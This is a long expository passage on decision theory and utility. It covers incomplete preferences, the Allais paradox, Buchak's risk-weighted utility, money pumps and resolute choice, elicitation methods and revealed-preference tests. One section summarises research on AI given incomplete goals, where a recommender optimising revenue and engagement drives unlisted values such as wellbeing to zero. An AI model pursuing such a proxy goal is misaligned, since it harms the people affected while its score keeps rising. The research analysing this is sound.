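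The rule does make her choices depend on her past. Someone with the same preferences who had never held the $41,000 job could take either of the last two careers. This seems a minor drawback, because her past affects her choice only when her preferences don't determine it.

Some defenders of coherence reply that people with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. Suppose there are equal chances that Ann will start in the army at $40,000 and be offered the priesthood, or start as a priest and be offered the army at $41,000. If she accepts only what she strictly prefers, she refuses both offers and has an even chance of the priesthood or the army at $40,000. If she commits in advance to accepting both, her chance of each career is the same, but the army pays $41,000. Under both functions in the table, refusing has a value of 50 and accepting has a value of 50.5.

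Under the commitment, the priesthood ranks above the worse-paid army career and below the better-paid one, which supplies the ranking Ann's preferences lacked. The same method can work when the offers are not equally likely. If Ann has a 30% chance of starting in the army and a 70% chance of starting as a priest, she can accept every offer of the priesthood and accept offers to leave it with probability three-sevenths. Her chance of being a priest stays at 70%, and she again gets a raise in the 30% of cases where she ends up in the army.

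This is a good argument for planning, but a weaker one for having complete preferences. Ann can compare whole plans and choose the one that both functions favour, without deciding whether she would rather be a soldier or a priest. An observer who saw only one run of her choices might not be able to distinguish her from someone with a complete ranking. Many separate choices would reveal the difference, because she would reliably choose the better-paid of two army careers, but a raise in army pay might not affect her choice between the army and the priesthood.

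The argument is stronger when Ann can't think ahead at the moment of choice but someone else can do it for her. A designer who builds a trading program that can't plan ahead, and who can predict the offers it will receive, may benefit from giving it a complete ranking. People choosing careers are seldom in that position because they don't know how likely each offer is, and a commitment that suits one set of odds may be bad for another.

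### Allais's lotteries

Independence faces a different challenge, from people who have clear preferences and see nothing wrong with them. The ticket lotteries described earlier are a small version of a pair of choices that Allais published in 1953, with prizes in francs:

| Lottery | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
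| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B, and D to C. Writing the prizes in millions, a preference for A over B requires

U(100) > 0.10 U(500) + 0.89 U(100) + 0.01 U(0).

Subtracting 0.89 U(100) from both sides gives

0.11 U(100) > 0.10 U(500) + 0.01 U(0).

A preference for D over C requires

0.10 U(500) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U(100) + 0.89 U(0).

Subtracting 0.89 U(0) from both sides gives

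0.10 U(500) + 0.01 U(0) > 0.11 U(100).

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality, so no utilities for the three prizes fit both preferences, however steeply or gently utility rises with money.

Decision theorists since the late 1970s have mostly used Allais's example as evidence that people don't maximise expected utility. Mongin (2019) argues that Allais meant it as a normative argument about how rational people may choose, which he developed around a conference on risk in Paris in 1952. If Allais was right, the pattern counts against the axiom even if few people show it.

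The Allais paradox is less common than its fame suggests. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern "fragile". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present each lottery as a list of probabilities instead of in stages. It tends to reverse when the risky option moves probability from the middle prize equally to the best and worst outcomes.

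Results vary widely between experiments. In a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which used imaginary prizes, 58.7% of the 75 respondents showed Allais's pattern and none showed the opposite one. In 1991, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered real prizes of up to about $26 and found Allais's pattern in 35.6% of participants and the opposite in 8.8%. Blavatskyy and colleagues point out that in a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller with small prizes, only 5% of participants violated expected utility in either direction when the prizes were imaginary, and 8% when they were real.

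Allais also devised a related test in which both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Yudkowsky's version of the paradox is of this kind. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but when both chances are halved, they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. This reversal is now called the common-ratio effect. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that this effect also depends systematically on the experiment's design.

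These results support expected utility as a description of small, clearly presented choices, but less so of high-stakes ones, since nobody can run the experiment with real prizes of 500 million francs.

### Giving more weight to the worst

Buchak defends Allais's pattern as rational with an example about coffee. One person enjoys the first cup and can't tolerate a second. Another enjoys every cup equally but is unwilling to risk having none. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two or none. Expected utility theory has to describe both with a utility curve that flattens after the first cup, which misdescribes the person who enjoys every cup equally.

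A theorem by Matthew Rabin adds to the suspicion that curved utility is the wrong explanation for some caution. If someone who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Refusing the small bet at every level of wealth implies that the utility of an extra dollar falls by at least an eleventh with each additional $210, and at that rate even an unlimited fortune adds only a limited amount of utility.

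Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, separates how much a person values each outcome from how much weight they give to the worse possibilities. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. For three outcomes, from worst to best, the value is

u(x₁) + r(p₂ + p₃)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

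If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose Ann's r(p) is p², so that she discounts unlikely improvements heavily. Suppose also that nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Lottery A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so she takes A. C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so she takes D. Going from certainty to a 99% chance lowers the weight on the first 100 million by about 0.02, while going from an 11% chance to a 10% chance lowers it by only about 0.002.

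Ann still has a utility function under this theory, and it is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. But she doesn't maximise its expected value, so anyone who assumes she does when inferring her utilities from her choices between gambles will get them wrong.

People could also choose A and D to avoid regretting that they refused a certain prize. If the money went to a charity and the chooser never learned the result, anyone who still chose A and D couldn't be doing so to avoid regret. Yudkowsky accepts that feelings of certainty can matter but doubts that a minute of them is worth much when millions of dollars are at stake. That objection applies less to Buchak's theory, which concerns how Ann weighs the possible results, not how she feels while she waits.

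### Keeping to a plan

Yudkowsky's money pump against people who violate independence uses a switch, and it can be adapted to Ann and Allais's lotteries. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay 100 million francs. For tickets 1 to 11, the prize depends on the switch. "Safe" pays 100 million, while "risky" pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Before the draw, "safe" is lottery A and "risky" is lottery B, so Ann prefers "safe". But if she learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11, she prefers "risky", because "safe" is worth 1 to her and "risky" is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65.

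The switch starts at "risky". Ann pays a centime to move it to "safe" and, if the ticket is 11 or lower, pays another to move it back. She has lost one or two centimes and gained nothing from moving the switch.

A person who foresees this can use "sophisticated choice", predicting their later choices and treating them as fixed. Ann would then refuse to pay the first centime if she expected to undo the change. But sophisticated choice is open to a different money pump. Suppose the switch starts at "safe", and Ann can pay a centime to change it to "risky" after the draw. She knows she will do so if the ticket is 11 or lower, so leaving the switch unlocked amounts to lottery B at a small cost. She would therefore pay a centime beforehand to lock it at "safe". Whatever ticket comes up, she is then a centime worse off than if she had paid nothing and never touched the switch.

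Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990, avoids both pumps. A resolute person picks the best plan at the start and carries it out. If Ann is resolute, she leaves the switch at "safe" without paying and keeps it there even if the ticket is 11 or lower.

Gustafsson objects that this requires Ann to act against her preferences at the moment of choice. When she learns that the ticket is low, she prefers "risky" by a wide margin and nothing prevents her from taking it. If she stays with "safe" because she now cares about keeping to her plan, then the description of the outcome should include keeping to it, and we no longer know that she violates independence. If she doesn't care about that, it is hard to see what reason she has to refuse "risky". The objection doesn't affect the rule for incomplete preferences, because that rule applies only to choices between options that Ann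 doesn't rank.

Anyone defending resolute choice has to argue that possibilities which are no longer open can still matter. Gustafsson's arguments assume that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach, and *On Money-Pump Arguments* identifies this as the assumption on which the whole chain relies. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that people who don't maximise expected utility must either give up this kind of forward-looking choice or fail to carry out their plans. His proof does not settle whether giving up the assumption is a mistake.

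Some people who would drop the independence axiom compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found consistent geometries without it. The comparison is logically fair, but a consistent theory of choice can still lead people to make bad decisions.

One of their examples comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, which judges gambles by how fast they make wealth grow over time. Suppose a bet raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. On average you gain 5% a round, but one head and one tail turn $100 into $90, so people who keep repeating the bet will almost certainly lose nearly all their wealth. A person who cares about long-run growth refuses the bet, but so does anyone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, and that person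 obeys independence. The example shows that the average payout is a bad guide to repeated bets, which expected utility theorists already believed.

A better case for taking the past into account involves a parent with one car to give away and two children who deserve it equally. The parent is indifferent between giving it to the son and giving it to the daughter, but prefers tossing a coin to either. This violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as each of them. If the coin landed in the daughter's favour, a parent who considered only what was still possible would want to toss it again. Almost everyone would say the daughter should get the car, because her brother has already had his chance.

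An expected utility theorist can answer that "she gets the car after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "she gets the car because her parent picked her". That seems a natural description of what the parent cares about, and it makes the parent's preferences consistent with independence. Such a description is harder to find for Ann. When she learns that her ticket is 11 or lower, no one has a claim on her as the brother had on the parent, and it is not clear why the 100 million francs that the other 89 tickets would have paid should stop her from taking the gamble she now prefers.

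## Writing utilities down and asking people for them

The most direct way to get a utility function for someone's values would be to write it by hand, listing everything that matters and deciding how much each thing counts. The list is very long, and leaving something out can do a lot of damage. Most practical work therefore relies on asking people questions, though their answers often depend on how the interviewer asks.

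### Too many parts to list

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Complexity of value*, argues that a goal written for a machine would have to contain a great deal of information if the machine could learn nothing more from people afterwards. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods. He argues that the list can't be shortened by treating freedom as just a means to happiness. A little more freedom often makes people a little happier, but a powerful machine whose only goal was happiness could achieve it without freedom, by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

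Individual items on the list are also hard to define. Yudkowsky imagines someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which first proposes tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each correction introduces a preference that nobody could have worked out from the earlier corrections, such as one for real relationships over imaginary ones. He thinks writing the full definition by hand would be at least as hard as writing a rule that recognises cats in pictures.

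He also claims that no short principle will generate the whole list, partly because hardly any string of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990. This is weak evidence because human values, unlike a random string, were produced by evolution and upbringing, which may well leave patterns that a shorter description could use. The failed attempts to find such a principle are more persuasive. Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to the compression of sensory information.

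Yudkowsky's most disputed claim is that value is fragile. A definition of value with 950 of its 1,000 bytes correct might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it. For example, it might describe a good life in every respect except that it didn't require anyone to be conscious. According to *In Praise of Boredom*, losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's potential value. Without boredom, a future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever.

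Critics reply that these are drastic omissions, and that the harm from an error depends on what kind of system pursues the flawed goal and whether anyone can correct it later. Yudkowsky is writing about goals specified by hand, but a program may be able to learn a definition that nobody can write down. Programs now recognise cats very well, for example, because engineers train them on labelled pictures.

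### A goal with something missing

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which leaving something out of a machine's goal is certain to be harmful. In their model, the world has several attributes and a person wants more of each, but a constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once. The machine receives a goal that includes only some of the attributes and pursues it as far as the constraint allows.

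Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers give the system a goal that contains only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and wellbeing:

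| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Score on the goal | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce. Past the midpoint, the loss of diversity and wellbeing outweighs any further gains in revenue and engagement, and the community ends up worse off than at the start. A designer who watched only the score would see it rise steadily throughout.

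Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to improve its score. That may be tolerable if the minimum isn't very bad. But their main theorem shows that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, full pursuit of an incomplete goal eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designers included.

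The theorem also requires that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Suppose instead that giving up one unit of wellbeing always yields exactly one unit of revenue, and that the two always count equally. The machine could then trade wellbeing for revenue forever without changing overall utility. The loss comes from diminishing returns, when each extra unit of revenue is worth less or requires giving up more wellbeing. Most human goods probably behave this way.

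The model's more doubtful assumption is that lowering one attribute always makes room for more of another. Exercise can improve both health and mood, so a machine that pursued health alone might not harm mood. The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps the same goal forever and never stops optimising it.

Relaxing those last assumptions helps. If the machine leaves every omitted attribute as it found it, any gain in its score is a gain in utility, but this is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed. People could instead revise the goal over time. If the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, they can guarantee an improvement by listing the attributes they currently care about most and updating the list when their priorities change. If the machine might be wasteful, they can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately. Revising the goal also requires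 people to know how much of one thing they would give up for another, which is what elicitation is supposed to find out.

### Questions about gambles

The standard gamble, which placed Bangkok at 3/4 on Ann's scale, is also used in medicine. A patient might choose between life with a chronic illness and a treatment that either cures or kills. If the patient is indifferent when the chance of a cure is 90%, life with the illness has a utility of 0.9 for them, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

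An interviewer can also keep the gamble fixed and vary the sure outcome. The sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble is the gamble's certainty equivalent. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave students nine choices between an even chance of €15 or €5 and a sure amount that rose from €5 to €15. If €5 has a utility of 0 and €15 a utility of 100, a student who finds €9 as good as the gamble gives €9 a utility of 50. An interviewer can then ask about an even chance of €5 or €9 to find the amount with a utility of 25, and keep dividing the range this way until the curve is detailed enough.

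Both methods give the wrong numbers for someone like Ann, from the example of Buchak's theory, who weights an improvement with probability p by p². If her true utility for Bangkok is 0.56, she will be indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 0.75, because 0.75² is about 0.56. The interviewer will then record her utility for Bangkok as 0.75. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives a similar example with cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly and treat losses differently from gains. An interviewer who wrongly assumes expected utility can exclude the person's true utility function from the set of candidates.

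Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe's trade-off method, published in 1996, avoids much of this problem. Suppose a coin toss will decide Ann's income. One option pays $60,000 on heads and $40,000 on tails. The other pays only $30,000 on tails, and Ann says how much it would have to pay on heads to be equally good. Suppose her answer is $75,000. If w is the weight she gives to heads, and incomes are in thousands, then

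w U(75) + (1 − w) U(30) = w U(60) + (1 − w) U(40),

which rearranges to

w [U(75) − U(60)] = (1 − w) [U(40) − U(30)].

The interviewer now repeats the question with $75,000 in place of $60,000, and Ann answers $95,000. This gives the same equation with U(95) − U(75) on the left. The step from $60,000 to $75,000 therefore adds as much utility as the step from $75,000 to $95,000, whatever w is. The gap between $30,000 and $40,000 is a fixed reference for comparing the other incomes. But each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

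### Scoring a job

The same method works without gambles if one attribute is used to measure another. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, use the example of an electric car that costs €30,000 and can travel 200 km on a charge. They ask two imaginary buyers what price would make a car with a range of 400 km equally good. One says €34,000 and the other €43,000.

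With enough answers like these, an interviewer can score each attribute separately and add up the scores. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out this approach for practical use in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The utility of an option x is

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ),

where each uᵢ scores one attribute from 0 to 1 and the weights kᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose the jobs open to Ben pay between $50,000 and $70,000, involve between 10 and 90 minutes of commuting a day, and are either dull or interesting. Suppose also that his scores for salary and commuting rise evenly from worst to best. The interviewer asks him to imagine a job that is worst on all three attributes and to name the raise that would be as good as cutting the commute to 10 minutes. He says $12,000. He says $8,000 for making the work interesting. Compared with the full $20,000 range in salary,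 these improvements are worth 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing 1, 0.6 and 0.4 by their total gives the weights in the table:

| Attribute | Weight | Job A | A's score | Job B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.5 | $70,000 | 1 | $60,000 | 0.5 |
| Commute | 0.3 | 90 minutes | 0 | 30 minutes | 0.75 |
| Work | 0.2 | Dull | 0 | Interesting | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | | 0.675 |

Ben should take job B, and the margin is worth $7,000 a year to him.

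The weights make sense only for these ranges. If the salary range extended to $90,000, the same answers would give salary a weight of about 0.67, even though Ben's preferences hadn't changed. Asking him to rate the importance of salary from 1 to 10 would be a poor substitute because the question doesn't specify a salary range.

Adding scores works only if Ben can compare two jobs without considering the attributes on which they are the same. If he would give up $12,000 for the shorter commute when the work is dull but only $5,000 when it is interesting, these weights can't represent his preferences. Choices between gambles require a stricter condition. Suppose one coin toss gives Ben either the best salary and commute or the worst of both, and another gives him either the best salary with the worst commute or the worst salary with the best commute. If the work is dull in every case, the formula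 gives both tosses a score of 0.4. If Ben prefers the second toss because it can't leave him with the worst of both, adding scores misrepresents his preferences. Keeney and Raiffa also describe a formula that multiplies scores as well as adding them. It can represent this preference, but it requires asking more questions and still needs an independence condition, though a weaker one.

Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of matching questions can recover the additive functions of two people, even if the answers don't show who gave them. Their proof assumes that each function consists of straight segments with known end points and that both people always answer without error, though real people are much less reliable.

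### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a well-known example of this in 1971, and David Grether and Charles Plott brought it to economists' attention in 1979. In a typical experiment, participants choose between a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one, then state the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, while far fewer do the opposite.

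Someone who acted on both answers would be open to a money pump. Suppose Ann prices a 90% chance of $10 at $8 and a 20% chance of $60 at $15, but prefers the 90% chance when choosing between them. A trader could sell her the riskier bet for $15, swap it for the safer one, and then buy the safer one back for $8, leaving her with no bet and $7 less.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) questions what these experiments show about preferences. Suppose everyone prefers the safer bet, but people choose the wrong bet 10% of the time and put the higher price on the wrong bet 40% of the time. Then 90% will choose the safer bet and only 60% will price it higher, although nobody's preferences have changed. Earlier researchers compared these two percentages, but the comparison can't distinguish errors like these from a real reversal of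 preferences.

They re-examined 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In roughly 70–80% of them, people took less risk when choosing than their valuations implied. But even under strict assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 45% of the earlier experiments and 23% of the recent ones had results that stable preferences could not produce. The discrepancy was statistically significant in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones.

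These tests are weak because they use only group totals. In the recent experiments, the same people made choices and gave valuations, which allows a more powerful test if preferences and errors follow normal distributions. Using that test, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. People tended to take less risk when choosing between a sure amount and a lottery than when valuing the lottery if it had two possible results, but the reverse was true if it had three. The usual account of preference reversals, in which choosing makes people more cautious, therefore looks too simple. Preferences still appear unstable, unless the assumption of normal distributions produced that result.

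### One person, several measures

Using only choices does not avoid the problem, because different choice tasks also give conflicting results. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin six tasks with real money at stake. In one, participants earned money by pumping up a balloon but lost it if the balloon burst, and everyone took less risk than someone maximising average winnings would. In another, they turned over cards for money until they stopped or hit a losing card, and 79% took more risk than such a person would. About 88% of participants were cautious in at least one task and risk-seeking in at least one other.

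People's rank in boldness also mostly didn't carry over from one task to another. The rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, with a median of 0.11. Pedroni and colleagues also fitted cumulative prospect theory to three of the tasks to see whether a richer model would reveal stable traits, but the estimates for the same person hardly correlated across tasks. Neither measurement error nor participants' skill with numbers explained much of the disagreement.

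Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks and found somewhat more agreement between tasks, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.37. For each pair of tasks, they also checked whether a single level of risk aversion could account for a student's choices in both. On average it could for 2.8 of the six pairs, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who chose at random. But a simulation that drew each task's choice independently from the whole group's answers produced results much like the real data.

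The tasks also gave different average levels of risk aversion. In the formula from the job survey, the estimates correspond to values of θ between about 1.2 and 2.6. Someone with those values would accept a gamble with even odds of doubling their income for life or cutting it by between 54% and 71%. Most respondents to the job survey refused to risk a 20% cut. The students were gambling for about €12, so the comparison mainly shows that it is unwise to apply a curve from small bets to large decisions.

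Some of the disagreement comes from confusion. *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* uses a common list of ten choices between lotteries, whose last choice tests whether people understood the instructions. Of the 100 participants, 16 failed. However, Holzmeister and Stefan found no reliable link between understanding the tasks and choosing consistently across them. The students in their study also rated how risky their choices were, and on average gave higher ratings in the tasks where they had taken more risk. They apparently knew that they were taking different amounts of risk, which is hard to explain if they were only making mistakes.

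Asking people to describe themselves gives steadier results. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. It estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks and 0.60 for questions about how often people do risky things, but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lotteries. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another. Self-descriptions are of limited use for building a utility function, because an answer such as "fairly willing to take risks" doesn't reveal what chance of Cardiff would make Ann give up Bangkok.

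### Whether there is a number to find

Slovic and others concluded from preference reversals that people often construct a preference when they hear a question, rather than report one they already had. The wording of the question affects the preference they construct. For example, choosing between two bets may draw attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price for each bet draws attention to the size of the prize.

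In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, though the digits had nothing to do with the products. But students still offered more for better versions of a product than for worse ones. Answers to a survey could therefore be consistent with each other even if their overall level was arbitrary.

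Later experiments found smaller effects. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same manipulation and reported very weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary goods, and none on the prices they put on lotteries. An irrelevant number can sometimes influence an answer, but it is not safe to assume that the effect is usually large.

Many economists also reply that people need practice with an unfamiliar question before their answers mean much. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran money pumps on participants who had reversed their preferences, and most stopped reversing after a few rounds of losses. This supports the view that careful procedures reduce inconsistency. But the participants may have learned to give matching answers without discovering what the bets had been worth to them all along. If practice does reveal those values, people who practise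 with different methods should arrive at the same ones.

Holzmeister and Stefan's results make carelessness alone a less likely explanation, but they don't show that the students would defend the whole pattern of their choices. Someone can know that one choice was riskier than another and still want to change it after seeing the two side by side. It seems most likely that people have fairly stable broad preferences, such as liking shorter commutes, but often work out the exact trade-offs only when someone asks.

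Rough estimates can still be enough for a decision. Job A pays Ben $10,000 more than job B, but he values B's shorter commute and more interesting work at $17,000 in total. He could cut both estimates by 40% and still prefer B. An interviewer can test a result like this by asking the questions in several formats and seeing whether any plausible set of answers changes it. When the options are closer in value, as they may be when a survey asks which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, the question format may determine the answer.

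## Fitting utility functions to people's choices

Economists who distrust people's answers to questions usually study what people choose instead. They collect many choices from one person and look for a utility function that would have produced them. Once they have fixed the list of outcomes, some patterns of choice fit no utility function.

### Testing for any utility function

Suppose Ann divides points between two accounts, x and y, and a coin toss decides which account pays her. On her first budget she can have up to 100 points in x, up to 50 in y, or a mixture, and she takes 20 in x and 40 in y. Her second budget reverses the limits, and she takes 40 in x and 20 in y.

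That second mixture would have used only 80% of her first budget, so by choosing 20 and 40 she revealed that she prefers 20 and 40. But 20 and 40 would also have used only 80% of her second budget, and she chose the second mixture instead. If more points are better, no utility function fits both choices.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference extends this test to chains of choices. If a chain reveals that Ann likes A at least as much as B, then she must never pick B when her budget would have covered A with some left over. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that any finite set of choices that obeys this axiom fits some utility function. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that this function can be continuous and concave, so that extra points add less and less utility.

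Afriat's proof builds the function. Write pᵢ for the prices in budget i and xᵢ for the mixture the person chose. The theorist looks for a utility uᵢ for each choice and a positive number λᵢ, the utility of a little more spending, so that every pair of choices satisfies

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

The last term is negative when xⱼ would have cost less than xᵢ. For Ann's two choices, each mixture would need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist. When they do exist, the utility of any other mixture x can be set to the smallest value of uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) across the budgets. Many other functions usually fit the same choices, so the person's utilities remain largely undetermined even when the choices pass the test.

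Almost everyone makes at least one inconsistent choice in a long series, so researchers also measure how inconsistent people are. To calculate Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, they shrink all the budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. Ann scores 0.8, because with budgets 20% smaller she could no longer afford the other mixture and have money left over. She would score no more than 0.8 even if her next hundred choices were perfectly consistent. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes alternatives that take more account of the number of violations, including one that adds up the cost of removing every contradictory cycle.

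### Scores from a Dutch panel

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 budgets of this kind to 1,182 adults in the Netherlands. Each point was worth €0.25, and a computer picked one round to pay out. The average score was 0.881. Silverman (2015), a co-author, reported a median score of 0.930 and a tenth percentile of 0.676, so the budgets had to shrink by about a third or more for a tenth of the participants.

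Older participants needed their budgets cut by 5.1 percentage points more than younger ones, and people on low incomes by 3.3 points more than people on high incomes. In a sample of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the money was associated with about 18% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues attribute this to decision-making skill. Adding measures of past income hardly changed the result, but wealthy people may have scored higher because they had more practice at dividing money between investments.

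A high score doesn't mean that the choices were good. Someone who puts every point in account x, even when y is much cheaper, gets a perfect score, although the coin is equally likely to pick either account. To catch choices like these, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. They also point out that people may look consistent because they follow a simple rule, and the ordering their choices reveal may then differ from their true one. Nor does a perfect score show that someone maximizes expected utility. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes an extended index that measures how far budgets must shrink before an expected utility function fits the choices.

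### Adding noise

Statistical models expect slips and try to learn from them. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility plus some random noise, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The most common version is the logit rule, which Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, trace to work by Duncan Luce in 1959 and Daniel McFadden in 1974:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[U(A) − U(B)]/τ))

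Here τ is the amount of noise. If A and B have equal utility, the person picks each half the time. If A's utility is higher by τ, the person picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2τ, 88% of the time.

Suppose Ben chooses between two jobs that differ only in commuting time, and in 50 such choices he takes the shorter commute 44 times. When the job with the longer commute pays $12,000 more, he takes each job 25 times out of 50. Set τ to 1, and let the shorter commute add c to a job's utility and each extra $1,000 of pay add b. The choices at equal pay give

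c = ln(44/6) ≈ 2.

At a pay gap of $12,000 the two jobs have equal utility, so 12b = c and b is about 0.17. The shorter commute is worth $12,000 to Ben, which is what he said when an interviewer asked him directly. We can also predict choices he hasn't made. If the job with the longer commute paid $6,000 more, he should take the other job 73% of the time. With data on several pay gaps, a single pair of values for b and c would rarely match every percentage exactly, so researchers pick the pair that makes the observed choices most probable.

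Setting τ to 1 was arbitrary, since doubling c, b and τ together leaves every probability unchanged. The $12,000 doesn't depend on the value chosen for τ, but the 2 does, so we can compare it with Ann's number only if we know that both people are equally noisy.

The rule also treats how often a person chooses something as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. Ben may have taken the longer commute six times because he wasn't paying attention, in which case the 2 reflects his concentration more than his preference between commutes. The problem is worse with gambles, where the same percentage can fit a moderately cautious person or an extremely cautious one. In 2018 Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed that when researchers add logit noise to the usual utility curves for risk, the predicted chance of taking the riskier gamble can fall as people become more cautious and then rise again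 towards 50%. This happens because very cautious curves squeeze the utilities of large sums so close together that the noise largely determines the predicted choice. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend letting the person's risk tolerance vary randomly instead.

The noise in the logit rule is also independent across options. A commuter might drive half the time and take a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the logit rule gives each of the three options a third of the trips, though the commuter would presumably still drive about half the time. More elaborate models let similar options share some of their noise.

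### Leaving out a motive

Every fit also depends on which terms the researcher includes in the utility function. Stanley and colleagues studied games in which one player chooses between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. If the total is fixed and the player starts with more, giving the stranger a dollar both helps the stranger and narrows the gap between them, so the choice can't show whether the player is generous or dislikes inequality.

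They therefore drew all the payoffs at random from one to five, which allows 625 different games, and compared 526 candidate utility functions. In the best one, most people gave positive weight to the stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what earlier models had assumed. A formula without a separate term for generosity might have produced stable estimates and predicted quite well, but it would have wrongly counted concern for the stranger as dislike of inequality.

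### How many people fit expected utility

In 1994 John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people to choose between 100 pairs of gambles, with prizes of up to £30, and to repeat the task on another day. They fitted expected utility and a range of rival theories to each person separately. At least one rival fitted significantly better than expected utility for about 61% of participants. But participants changed their answers to roughly a quarter of the questions the second time, and Hey and Orme suggested that expected utility plus noise might be a reasonable description of their choices.

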